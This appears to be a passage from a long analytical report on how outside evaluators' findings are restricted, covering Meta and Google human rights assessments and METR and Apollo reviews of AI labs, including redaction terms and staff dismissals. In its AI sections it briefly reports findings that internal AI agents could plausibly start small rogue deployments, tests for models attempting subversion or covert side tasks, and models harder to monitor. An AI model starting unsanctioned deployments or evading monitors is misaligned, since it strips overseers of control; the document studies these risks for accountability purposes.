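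EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had already said the pilot's terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Apollo went ahead anyway, presumably because it expected to learn something and to gain more access later. Its right to explain the limits on its work publicly has been useful, since outsiders now know about the restriction months before any report. But Chen's reply suggests that an evaluator that speaks up may annoy the people who decide what it sees next.

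### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, less than three weeks after Altman's promise and at about the time it was negotiating how outsiders would talk to its staff. Korbak had been the technical point of contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation.

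OpenAI said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". Press reports said they were accused of sharing confidential information. Koch (2026) writes in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the recipients were reportedly outside evaluators. Koch, who helps AI whistleblowers, points out that OpenAI repeated the accusation without publishing further evidence.

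The researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their own account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies. They do not believe their dealings with outsiders went beyond what their jobs required. They write that Korbak tried to follow the company's policies as they stood while OpenAI was still developing the rules for an unprecedented investigation. He thought close communication with the outside investigators was essential to building trust.

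Balesni had been working on an agreement between companies to keep models' reasoning readable. He says he coordinated the work with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. According to Koch, he was told that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations.

Wang's case seems to have little to do with evaluators. She had access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove that access, which it failed to do. She says she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. All three also deny leaking a story to *The Information* about new model designs that would be harder to monitor.

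Outsiders can't tell who is right. A researcher acting in good faith can still hand over something he had no authority to share, and most companies would treat that as serious. OpenAI may also have evidence that it can't publish without disclosing the information it wants to protect. According to the letter, though, the rules were unclear at the time. If so, employees who want to keep their jobs will now stay well within what they guess the limits to be.

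The dismissals are bad for interviews even if they were justified. An employee who knows that a monitoring system often fails has to decide whether telling an evaluator is part of the job or a breach of confidentiality, and saying nothing is safe. Korbak and colleagues write that former colleagues have become afraid to speak and work in ways that used to be normal at OpenAI. They have an interest in how people see their dismissal, but the fear they describe is what one would expect after it. The stakes are far lower than in Xinjiang, where a worker risked detention, but in both places an interviewer may hear only good news because people can get in trouble for giving bad news.

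The letter also said OpenAI might use the dismissals as a reason to end its work with METR or to give evaluators much narrower access. OpenAI did not end that work. The prediction about access has proved more accurate, though no public evidence shows that the dismissals were the reason.

The approved lists can be seen as a partial answer to the letter, which asked OpenAI to explain clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Someone on the list knows that the company has agreed to the conversation. But an engineer who isn't on the list can't report something to Apollo privately, because Apollo must involve OpenAI before hearing the substance, and a factory worker has the same problem when a supervisor can see who enters the interview room.

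Statements from employees are also hard to use. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule is reasonable because one engineer may be misinformed, and a document is better evidence than a remark. Apollo can still use a remark as a lead. But if the only evidence is what several people remember, OpenAI can keep it out of the report by declining to attest. Apollo can then report only that OpenAI declined and how this limits Apollo's conclusions. If only a few people knew the information, asking OpenAI to attest to it may also reveal who talked.

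A lab could remove much of the risk to employees by promising in writing not to discipline anyone for answering an evaluator's questions honestly and within the agreed security rules. Evaluators could then choose whom to interview from a full staff list and keep the names from management. Neither measure would require the lab to give evaluators access to more files. The promise would protect employees only if the lab kept it, and after the dismissals some of OpenAI's staff may want to see someone else rely on it first.

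## Withheld and delayed human rights reports

Even when an evaluator gets good access and writes a frank report, the client may keep it private. The UN's Guiding Principles allow this. Meta, which owns Facebook, has released its human rights assessments in several forms, and its most contested decision was how to release the one on India.

### Meta's assessment in India

India is Facebook's largest market by users. In 2019 civil society groups published several reports criticising how the company moderated posts there. Facebook hired the American law firm Foley Hoag to assess its effects on human rights in the country. The firm was well qualified. It says in *A Human Rights Impact Assessment of Microsoft's Enterprise Cloud and AI Technologies* (2023) that its human rights practice completed the world's first human rights impact assessment and helped to draft the Guiding Principles.

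Accounts differ on when the India assessment began. Meta's first annual human rights report dates the commission to late 2019 and the launch to March 2020. *India Journalism* (2021), a post by a *Wall Street Journal* reporter about his own story, gives mid-2020. Access Now's *Meta’s Treatment of the India Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2022), a letter from digital rights groups, says it began only after the *Journal* had exposed bias in Facebook's Indian office. The date bears on whether Facebook was looking for problems on its own initiative or responding to a scandal. Ankhi Das, Facebook's most senior executive in India, resigned in October 2020. The *Journal* had reported that she stopped the company from removing accounts of ruling-party members, some of whom had called for violence against Muslims.

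Foley Hoag interviewed at least 40 activists, academics and journalists, and surveyed more than 2,000 people. Its research ended on 30 June 2021.

On 12 November 2021 the *Journal* reported that groups that had given the law firm hundreds of examples of inflammatory posts were complaining that Facebook's human rights team had narrowed the draft's scope and was delaying it. Ratik Asokan of India Civil Watch International said the company was raising technical objections through the law firm, for instance about what counted as hate speech. "They are trying to kill it," he said. No draft has become public, so outsiders can't check this. A client may also have good reasons to question a definition in a draft.

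On 3 January 2022, civil society groups wrote to Meta asking for the complete, unredacted assessment. The version of the letter in APC's *Release of the Human Rights Impact Assessment of Facebook in India* (2022) has 21 signatories, including Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch. Later that month, Foley Hoag said in a Reuters story carried by Onmanorama (2022) that it had taken "numerous steps" to finish the work fairly and independently. Meta didn't answer Reuters' questions about the alleged narrowing.

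In July 2022 Meta released a four-page summary of the assessment that it had written itself, as part of its annual human rights report. It then told Human Rights Watch that it had no plans to publish anything more about the assessment, according to the group's *Meta and Hate Speech in India*.

### What the four pages contained

Meta wrote that Foley Hoag had found that its platforms could be connected to serious risks "caused by third parties", including incitement to violence. It also passed on some praise, including that its platforms had given civil society an invaluable space to organise.

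Meta wrote that civil society groups had made several allegations of political bias in its moderation, and that the assessors "did not assess or reach conclusions about whether such bias existed". This was the most contentious question, and Human Rights Watch points out that Meta did not explain why the assessors left it unexamined. Foley Hoag may have lacked the data or considered the question outside its remit, or Meta may have objected to it.

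Meta named the areas the recommendations covered, such as content moderation, but did not disclose the recommendations. TIME noted that the next seven paragraphs described what the company was already doing in India. Some of those measures dated from 2021 and 2022, so Foley Hoag could hardly have assessed them all before its research ended.

One interviewee, the legal scholar Ritumbra Manuvie, told TIME that she and others had warned Foley Hoag about groups using Facebook to hunt down interfaith couples and expose their personal details. Meta's summary doesn't mention this, and readers who hadn't taken part had no way to notice the omission.

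Meta also attached a disclaimer saying that publishing the summary did not mean it accepted any of Foley Hoag's findings or the methods behind them. This looks like routine legal caution, because Meta attached nearly the same words to its response on Israel and Palestine, where it agreed to carry out many of the recommendations. In *Meta*, the free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19 took the disclaimer as a sign that Meta disagreed with the assessment, which is probably too strong a reading. In the Indian case, though, readers couldn't see the findings that Meta was disclaiming.

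### Meta's security reasons

Meta said it had published only a summary to reduce security risks. It cited Principle 21's condition that disclosures should not endanger affected people or staff. Miranda Sissons, its director of human rights, gave Reuters a similar explanation (Arab News, *Facebook-owner Meta releases first human rights report*). In an August 2022 statement, Meta (2022) added that it had consulted human rights and legal experts, and that no other technology company had published anything from an assessment of a single country.

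The groups behind the Access Now letter, though critical of Meta, accepted that such an assessment could expose the company's staff to legal liability or government retaliation. Interviewees could also be in danger. Foley Hoag had kept their names from Meta, but details in a report can still identify people.

ARTICLE 19 proposed that Meta publish a detailed report and remove only what was necessary to protect people. Cutting names, places, quotations and examples of particular posts would have removed most of the danger. A recommendation to hire more moderators for a certain language would be unlikely to put anyone at risk. The most dangerous finding would have been that Meta favoured the ruling party, but according to Meta, the assessors reached no conclusion on that.

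If a chapter discussed one party's politicians, readers in India would recognize the party even with its name blacked out, so Meta might have had to remove the whole chapter. But that wouldn't explain why Meta withheld every recommendation.

Meta published more about Cambodia than about India. In May 2020 it released an executive summary and recommendations for Cambodia, even though the "security environment" and the pandemic had stopped it from briefing affected people there. India may have been more dangerous for Meta's staff, but Meta never explained why it published less there. The Access Now letter asked Meta to at least tell Indian civil society more about the security concerns.

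Evaluators can avoid much of this problem by writing for publication from the start. The Danish Institute for Human Rights, whose guidance Meta says it consulted for the summary, advises drafting the report with sensitive information in mind. Evaluators can then put dangerous details in a private annex, which is much easier than removing them from a finished text.

### The review of Israel and Palestine

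In May 2021, protests over the eviction of Palestinian families in East Jerusalem grew into fighting between Israel and Hamas. Civil society groups complained that Meta was restricting Palestinian speech. That September, the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its content decisions, recommended that an independent party examine whether Meta moderated Arabic and Hebrew without bias, and that Meta publish the report. Meta commissioned BSR, the consultancy that had assessed Facebook in Myanmar, although Meta (2022) says planning for a review had already begun.

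BSR worked from September 2021 to April 2022. According to the Access Now letter, Meta had promised the report for the first quarter of 2022 and then delayed it twice. The report came out in Arabic, English and Hebrew on 22 September, about five months after BSR finished.

BSR concluded that Meta's actions appeared to have harmed Palestinian users' freedom of expression and right to non-discrimination, among other rights. It found no intentional bias but several instances of unintentional bias. Meta had software to detect hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew. It wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user, and apparently left up more Hebrew content that broke its rules. In one case, a contractor's worker copied terms from an American sanctions list and blocked the hashtag #AlAqsa. The list named an armed group, but people were using the hashtag for one of Islam's holiest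 mosques.

The Oversight Board hadn't defined "bias", so BSR wrote its own definition, which separated deliberate unfairness from neutral rules with unequal effects. Foley Hoag could presumably have done something similar in India, so the difficulty of the question doesn't adequately explain why it was left out.

BSR made 21 recommendations, and Meta responded to each. It agreed to carry out ten and parts of four others, was still considering six, and rejected one, a proposal to fund research on counterterrorism law. Outsiders could follow its progress until Meta (2025) issued a final update in December 2025. Marwa Fatafta of Access Now said there was now proof of the bias that Palestinians had long alleged.

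This wasn't full publication either. The ten pages are a summary, and BSR said the internal data it had used wasn't good enough for detailed release. But BSR wrote the summary itself and included the recommendations.

| Meta's assessment | Period of work | Released | What the public received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myanmar | May–September 2018 | November 2018 | Full report |
| Cambodia, Indonesia, Sri Lanka | Finished by May 2020 | May 2020 | Executive summaries, recommendations and Meta's replies |
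| Philippines | February–July 2020 | December 2021 | Executive summary and Meta's replies to 40 recommendations |
| End-to-end encryption | From October 2019 | April 2022 | Full report and Meta's reply |
| India | March 2020–June 2021 (research) | July 2022 | Four pages by Meta, without the recommendations |
| Israel and Palestine | September 2021–April 2022 | September 2022 | Ten pages by BSR with 21 recommendations, and Meta's replies |

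India stands out in this list. Israel and Palestine is also a sensitive subject, so security concerns alone don't explain why Meta released so much more about it than about India. The Israel and Palestine review covered a few weeks rather than a whole country's problems, which may have made it easier to publish. Before the review was complete, the Oversight Board had also publicly asked for a published report, so withholding it would have meant openly defying a body that Meta had created. Two cases are too few to show how much each of these factors mattered.

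### Google and Project Nimbus

In May 2021 Google announced that it would take part in Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud computing to Israel's government and military. More than three years later the public learned that Google had sought outside advice on human rights before signing.

The first account is a December 2024 *New York Times* report, reprinted in Deccan Herald as *Google worried Israeli contract could enable human rights violations*. It draws on documents that Google staff prepared for executives. BSR had advised Google not to provide AI tools to Israel's military and other sensitive customers, and to check that customers used the services as intended. BSR also wanted the contract to include Google's AI principles, which then ruled out uses such as weapons and surveillance.

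The Israeli government didn't add the principles, but it agreed that Google could suspend customers who broke its terms of service or acceptable use policy. The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025) reports that Google expected "very limited visibility" into what its customers did. It also cites the outlet's 2022 reporting that Israeli state customers, including the defence ministry, had access to the full range of Google's AI tools.

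Reporters saw Google's account of BSR's advice but not BSR's own report, so outsiders can't tell how long the assessment was, what evidence BSR had, or whether it was a full human rights impact assessment or a quicker review of the deal. The documents support the claim that BSR gave this advice before Google signed, and that Google went ahead without all the conditions BSR wanted.

Google told the *Times* that Nimbus was for ministries using its commercial cloud under its usual policies, and was "not directed at highly sensitive, classified or military workloads" relevant to weapons or intelligence. It also said it had a consistent process for reviewing such contracts. Google declined to answer detailed questions from The Intercept and repeated an old statement. BSR didn't respond. In its replies to the two publications, Google neither disputed the account of BSR's advice nor explained why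 it hadn't published the advice.

Google deserves some credit for hiring BSR before it entered the Nimbus contract. EFF (2024), a letter the Electronic Frontier Foundation sent to Google about Nimbus in September 2024, cites a principle that assessments should begin early enough to inform new partnerships, and asks what Google had done before entering the contract. Google could have answered that it had hired BSR, but readers would then have wanted to know what BSR said.

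Investors have tried to get more information. In 2025 the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, opposed a shareholder proposal for an outside audit of how customers in conflict zones use its products, saying its existing oversight was enough. Fortune (2026) reports that Norway's sovereign wealth fund backed another proposal on government contracts. Alphabet replied that its disclosures "already provide meaningful transparency", and two Jewish organisations objected that the proposal singled out Israel. Shareholders voting on such proposals would have good reason to want BSR's advice.

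### What readers can infer from each kind of release

When a client publishes the full report, readers can check whether the evidence supports the conclusions and look for missing subjects. Latonero and Agarwal had the full text of BSR's report on Facebook in Myanmar, so they could show that BSR had neglected News Feed. They couldn't see what had changed between drafts. Facebook still chose the release date, which was just before the 2018 US midterm elections.

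Marked redactions show readers where text is missing and roughly how much, and readers can accept two blacked-out names more easily than a missing chapter. A trusted outsider can also read the hidden passages and say whether they would change a reader's understanding of the report, as METR did with the parts that Anthropic had cut from its risk report. Meta's critics were asking for something like this with its human rights report on India.

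A summary written by the client deserves more suspicion. Readers can generally believe the awkward parts, such as Meta's admission that nobody had assessed political bias, because a company has little reason to invent them. The praise may be accurate too, but it could come from the one favourable paragraph in a long, critical report. If the summary doesn't mention a problem, the evaluator may still have found one. Microsoft has also used this format. Davies and Abraham (2026), in *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry*, report that in June 2026 the company completed its inquiry into the Israeli military's use of its cloud. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation Follow Up* describes the company's regular human rights programme, much as Meta's summary did.

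Readers can also learn something from a company's silence, but only if they know that a report exists. Suppose half of all reports are damaging, and companies withhold 80% of the damaging ones and 20% of the mild ones. A report that readers know a company has withheld then has an 80% chance of being damaging. If genuine security concerns lead companies to withhold 60% of the mild reports instead, the chance drops to 57%. This is why a vague appeal to security helps a company that is withholding a damaging report. Google's silence did it little harm because for nearly four years the public didn't know that BSR had given it any advice.

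### When a delay amounts to suppression

A long delay may do little harm if the report comes out before the important decision. Meta published its Philippines assessment 17 months after the work ended, but still before the country's 2022 presidential election, and responded to the assessment with commitments to prepare for that election.

With Nimbus, Google had to decide whether to sign and on what terms. If BSR's advice had been public in early 2021, employees and investors could have pressed Google to insist on BSR's conditions during negotiations. By December 2024, the contract had been running for years. According to an internal report that The Intercept saw, Israel could extend it to up to 23 years, and Google had only a limited ability to walk away. The advice may still influence Google's next contract, but publishing it after Google had signed this one was almost as bad as not publishing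 it.

Clients sometimes use a delay to fix problems. By the time BSR's review of Israel and Palestine was published, Meta had launched a Hebrew detection system and tightened control over its list of blocked hashtags. But when BSR wrote its report, users who hadn't appealed Meta's wrongful removal of their posts still had penalties on their accounts. They had no public finding to cite during the five months between the end of BSR's work and the report's release.

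### Would compulsory publication deter candour?

Companies might commission fewer assessments, or gentler ones, if they had to publish the results. A frank report can help people who sue the company, and evaluators may write less frankly for the public than for executives in private.

BSR's own work offers some support for this. In private, it told Google not to give AI to Israel's military. Of its 21 published recommendations to Meta, eight begin with "review", "assess" or "continue", which commit a company to little. The comparison is loose, because one job was advice on a deal and the other was a review of past events. The published review also reported unintentional bias, a finding Meta probably didn't welcome. The private advice was blunter, but Google didn't adopt BSR's main safeguards.

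The reaction to Meta may also discourage other companies from publishing, since they could conclude that silence is safer. Rights groups accused Meta of whitewashing when it published four pages on India, while Google published nothing from BSR and was not criticized over BSR's advice until the documents reached the press.

Microsoft is the best counterexample. Open MIC's *Microsoft’s 2023 HRIA Misses the Mark on Expectations for the Tech Sector* recounts that in October 2021 the company promised shareholders it would publish an independent assessment of its work for American police and immigration agencies, and in return they withdrew their resolution. Microsoft hired Foley Hoag, the same firm that had assessed Meta in India. According to AFSC, a Quaker organisation, the firm would design the report's structure with Microsoft but keep editorial control over the contents. AFSC expected the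 report in late 2022, but it came out in June 2023.

Microsoft commissioned the work and Foley Hoag accepted it despite the promise of publication, and the published report still contained at least one unwelcome recommendation. In a later proposal, included in a Microsoft filing, shareholders said that Foley Hoag had advised the company to assess its military contracts and that Microsoft had never publicly confirmed doing so. That advice came two years before journalists revealed how an Israeli intelligence unit was using Microsoft's cloud. Because the report was public, shareholders could ask what had happened to the recommendation.

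Open MIC, which works with investors, was disappointed with the report. It is unclear from this criticism whether publication made Foley Hoag more cautious, because nobody has a private version to compare. Microsoft agreed to publish under pressure from shareholders, but it could have refused. Companies with more to hide might respond differently to a legal requirement.

Requiring companies to publish the assessments they commission could lead to fewer assessments if commissioning them is voluntary, because a company can avoid embarrassment by not commissioning one. If assessments are compulsory, a company can't do this, though it may try to narrow the scope or hire a milder evaluator.

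ARTICLE 19 and the Access Now letter also made a smaller demand, that Meta publish the terms on which it hires evaluators, including who has the authority to release the report. This would do little to discourage frank findings, because it concerns the contract rather than the results. If companies published those terms when the work began, outsiders would also know that a report was coming and could ask about it if it never appeared.

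## Redaction and timing in AI evaluations

Nobody outside Meta and Foley Hoag can tell how the India draft changed before Meta reduced it to four pages. METR has been more open about its own drafts. For some of its reviews of Anthropic, it has published the dates each side sent text to the other, what Anthropic could remove, and which criticisms were dropped during drafting.

### One review from draft to release

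In February 2026 Anthropic wrote a report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 might act on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. According to an appendix to METR's outside review, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic sent a small METR team a draft with its proposed redactions on 11 February, and the two sides discussed it in a shared Slack channel. METR sent Anthropic a draft of its review on 25 February. Anthropic then revised its own report and returned it on 3 March. The next day METR submitted its review for Anthropic's approval, and METR published the review on 12 March.

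METR changed one passage during the approval stage, rewording a minor criticism so that it revealed less about how training had changed between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. None of METR's major conclusions depended on the information it removed.

The earlier exchange changed much more. After Anthropic revised its report, METR dropped two significant criticisms and six minor ones. This is partly a success, because the criticisms led Anthropic to write a better report. But someone who read only the final review would see a milder verdict and not know that the evaluator had helped improve the report it was judging. METR avoided this by publishing reviews of both drafts, and METR (2026) recommended that readers use the review of the first. Readers had less information in the previous autumn's pilot. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) contained three significant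 issues and nine minor ones, and a footnote mentioned that an earlier draft had contained six significant and 17 minor.

METR withdrew or softened some criticisms because of non-public information that Anthropic gave it privately, and it marked where it had done so. Other private answers made Anthropic's evidence look weaker. Anthropic told METR that a scan for rewards for seeking power had failed to run on 4% of its training environments, and that an experiment on covert side tasks had methodological problems. METR published both facts, so a lab that can keep non-public information out of a review doesn't always do so.

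In METR's next review, the accuracy check, which normally protects the client from the evaluator's mistakes, exposed a mistake by Anthropic. Anthropic had surveyed 16 employees on whether Opus 4.6 could, with modest extra tools, replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Three thought it likely and two thought it already possible. Anthropic followed up with those five and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But it told METR privately that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR (2026) listed this as a significant problem because Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. METR expected Anthropic to correct its public report.

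### From approving reports to redacting them

Anthropic could have blocked both of these reviews, because METR's nondisclosure agreement gave the lab a general veto as well as the right to redact sensitive information. Anthropic didn't use the veto, and it made no redactions to the second review. It also let METR say publicly that each review was under way, so people would have noticed if one never appeared. METR still wanted labs to have only the right to redact in future, without a veto.

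OpenAI has a similar power because its contracts require evaluators to get its written approval before publishing. In a forum comment, Lucas Sato of METR said that the published version of METR's 2025 report on GPT-5 left out details of a checklist on which OpenAI had confirmed METR's assumptions, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR had given OpenAI on 1 August. Sato said that none of this affected METR's conclusions.

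By November 2026, METR had better terms with Anthropic. Anthropic could redact any non-public information but could no longer veto a conclusion. METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether any finding depended significantly on it.

System cards still use the older arrangement. METR tested Claude Mythos 5.1 over ten business days and drafted a summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR signed off on the final text (METR, 2026). METR explains this at the top of its own copy. Some editing is understandable because the system card is Anthropic's document. But most readers will encounter METR's findings there, and an evaluator negotiating over a few paragraphs just before a launch is in a weak position to insist on a sentence.

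Giving up the veto is a real concession, because a lab that can only redact a report can remove the evidence for a conclusion it dislikes but not the conclusion itself. Deeper access gives evaluators better evidence, but it also lets the lab redact a larger share of that evidence. Evaluators who test a model through the public interface learn almost nothing that the lab could class as non-public, while those who work inside the lab for weeks learn almost entirely things that it could.

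### The Frontier Risk Report

METR dropped the requirement for company approval for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a joint assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI published in May 2026. METR assessed whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly could start small rogue deployments but couldn't make them highly robust against security measures. It expected their robustness to increase substantially in the following months.

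Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and answered questions about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which of their non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. It sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy and made small edits for accuracy or to add information. No company had the right to approve the public report.

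However, any company could have left silently before approving the use of its information. Suppose ten companies enter such a pilot and three have serious problems. If two of those three withdraw, readers see one troubled company out of eight, or about 13%, when the true figure is 30%. The public report names four participants, but readers can't know whether a fifth started and then left. The option to leave also gives evaluators a reason not to provoke the companies that stay.

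METR writes that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that this affected the design of the pilot and some smaller judgement calls. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It noted redactions in the text only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, so the companies removed some interesting supporting details without notice to readers.

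A careful author would cut an indefensible claim for any client, and METR stands by its conclusions. Its high bar for contesting redactions matters more. METR takes no money from the labs, yet it gave way on points it might have contested if it hadn't needed their cooperation again. METR's admission of this is strong evidence that dependence on access can influence an evaluator, because METR had no reason to invent something that weakens its own report.

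The terms were still a substantial improvement. METR could publish an uncomfortable conclusion about four large companies without needing their agreement. It described the exercise as a pilot not designed to provide robust accountability, and it wants clearer standards for what companies must disclose next time.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

In August 2026 METR began a much deeper study of a single company, Anthropic. It wanted to know whether the company's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration came from AI doing AI research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews.

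*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what Anthropic showed it, which includes measures of several stages of training, the computing power that went into each area, benchmark scores for internal models, and forecasts for a future model. METR did not request or receive permission to use the unreleased models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that Anthropic could decline individual requests, but that the access still exceeded METR's expectations.

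METR published its main estimate on 5 November, that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR calls this highly uncertain and wouldn't be surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores on the index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9. METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. It says Anthropic may have understated its earlier scores, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models, which would explain the gap.

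METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but it is substantially unsure about that too.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a statement that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for them. METR couldn't describe some of the redactions clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to hide. In place of the evidence, it published a table of the important items it could and couldn't discuss.

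The redactions mattered much more in November, when the missing text was the core of the case, than in March. In its March review of the sabotage report, METR found that disclosing the five passages Anthropic had cut would do the lab some harm without adding much to the public's understanding of the risk. METR corrected one label and thought that Anthropic could publish part of one passage with little harm, but the missing text had little influence on its conclusions.

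This isn't a reason to distrust the estimate, because METR kept control of its methods and conclusions and has twice told readers that a report by Anthropic had serious weaknesses. The bigger problem is that outside researchers can't interpret the redacted evidence for themselves. METR writes that much of it had several plausible readings, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both significantly uncertain about it, so outside researchers might disagree with METR if they could see it. The published range of 1.1 to 2.9 runs from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling, and readers who want a narrower answer have to rely on METR's judgement of the redacted evidence.

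Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR had found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop research from accelerating further. A government deciding whether to act would care about that conclusion at least as much as about the current speed, but it can't check the reasoning behind it.

Anthropic did allow METR to publish an awkward main finding, that the company was speeding up AI development. On 12 September, in the middle of METR's study, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the industry to slow down. Chan and Huamani (2026) pointed out the contrast in the first sentence of their Associated Press story, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. They also reported that Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public later in November, and some investors may have liked the finding.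 The case therefore shows that an awkward conclusion can survive redaction, but not that a conclusion purely bad for the client would.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR's work also allowed a rare comparison between what a lab told the public and what it wrote in private at the same time.

Anthropic published its August risk report on 14 August. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said that AI assistance had made its research significantly faster, but that it didn't yet believe AI had doubled the speed. Brinsa quotes the public wording as "but not yet by a factor of 2".

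Anthropic was less confident in the private version, which METR read. According to Brinsa, the company's central estimate was just below two, and it thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. It then added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

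The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's best guess. But a reader who sees "not yet" will imagine a comfortable distance from the threshold, which could mean 1.3 or 1.5. Anthropic knew that the distance was tiny and that it might already have crossed the threshold. This mattered because Anthropic uses thresholds to decide when a risk needs more attention. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

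METR's figure of 1.9 compares how fast scores are rising now with how fast they rose earlier, whatever the cause. Anthropic's August statement compared its research with and without help from AI, so METR's figure doesn't by itself contradict it. The private wording is stronger evidence than METR's figure that the public version was worded too confidently.

Commercial secrecy doesn't explain this gap well. A rival could learn something from the training figures behind the estimate, but very little from knowing that Anthropic thought the true number might be above two. Anthropic may have wanted a shorter summary, and it evidently let METR disclose the private wording later, when it could have redacted it. Still, the redaction removed the company's doubt about its own reassurance, and nobody outside could have noticed without an evaluator who had both versions. That is a good reason to always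 give the evaluator the private version and let it report any difference in confidence, even when it can't report the numbers.

### Anthropic's reason and the letter to Parliament

Anthropic described its redactions to METR's November assessment as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a reasonable argument. If Anthropic has found ways to double its speed, publishing them could help others do the same, which people alarmed by METR's findings would hardly want. But the same redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors. An outsider can't tell which purpose was behind a particular redaction, because both would lead to the same one.

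On 27 November, Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Anthropic about METR's report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland replied on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). White said that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but couldn't give the committee the unredacted report or the omitted information. White called this information highly commercially sensitive and repeated that it could speed up other developers.

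Although Anthropic agrees with the report, White also conceded that the company's redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work", and described this as a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

But a parliamentary committee doesn't train AI models, so the argument about helping rivals applies to it only if the information would leak or the committee would publish it. Both are possible, since committees often publish the evidence they receive and every additional reader adds some risk of a leak. White doesn't say whether Anthropic considered letting a few members or their advisers read the evidence in confidence, without keeping a copy. White also doesn't offer to let someone else read it on the committee's behalf. The letter praises Anthropic's work with the British government's AI Security Institute, whose staff already handle sensitive information about models and could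 judge whether the hidden evidence supports METR's conclusions.

Like Meta's appeal to security over India, Anthropic's reason may justify much of the secrecy without justifying all of it. It supports keeping the evidence from competitors but doesn't explain why METR should be the only outside reader.

Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the report at all. He suggests that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full version. A subpoena would get around the refusal, but labs that expect subpoenas may become more careful about what they write down or show a voluntary evaluator.

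### What OpenAI's evaluators may publish

The publication terms of OpenAI's embedded pilot are stricter in one respect than those METR had at Anthropic, because evaluators can't publish findings about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

Secrecy about an unreleased product is normal, but several of the pilot's questions concern what happens inside OpenAI. For example, Apollo is testing the claim that models haven't attempted subversion during internal use. If a model that OpenAI never released had made such an attempt, Apollo might be unable to publish the finding that refuted the claim. A few months earlier, OpenAI had accepted more openness in the Frontier Risk Report, which drew conclusions about the internal agents of all four companies, though METR combined the evidence and allowed the companies to anonymise it.

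The rule on attesting to what staff tell Apollo also gives OpenAI more control than a redaction right would. To redact a finding, the client has to ask the evaluator to remove something it has already written down. Under attestation, a staff member's account stays out of the public report unless OpenAI acts, so a slow reply can have the same effect as a refusal, especially in a project that lasts only a few months.

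Under the terms, a committee of the board receives an unredacted copy, a protection that Anthropic's arrangement with METR wasn't reported to have. Managers who remove a damaging passage from the public version can't also keep it from the directors who oversee them, and those directors may have the authority to demand changes. This could help a lot if the main danger is that bad news doesn't reach the board. It helps people outside OpenAI less, because they have to trust that the committee read the passage, understood it and acted. Directors also have their own reasons to avoid a public scandal.

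OpenAI could keep the details of its internal models private and still let an evaluator state whether the omitted findings would change the published conclusion. METR already has that right at Anthropic. Readers would then know whether a favourable conclusion also applies to OpenAI's internal models or only to the models it sells.

### How long the public waits

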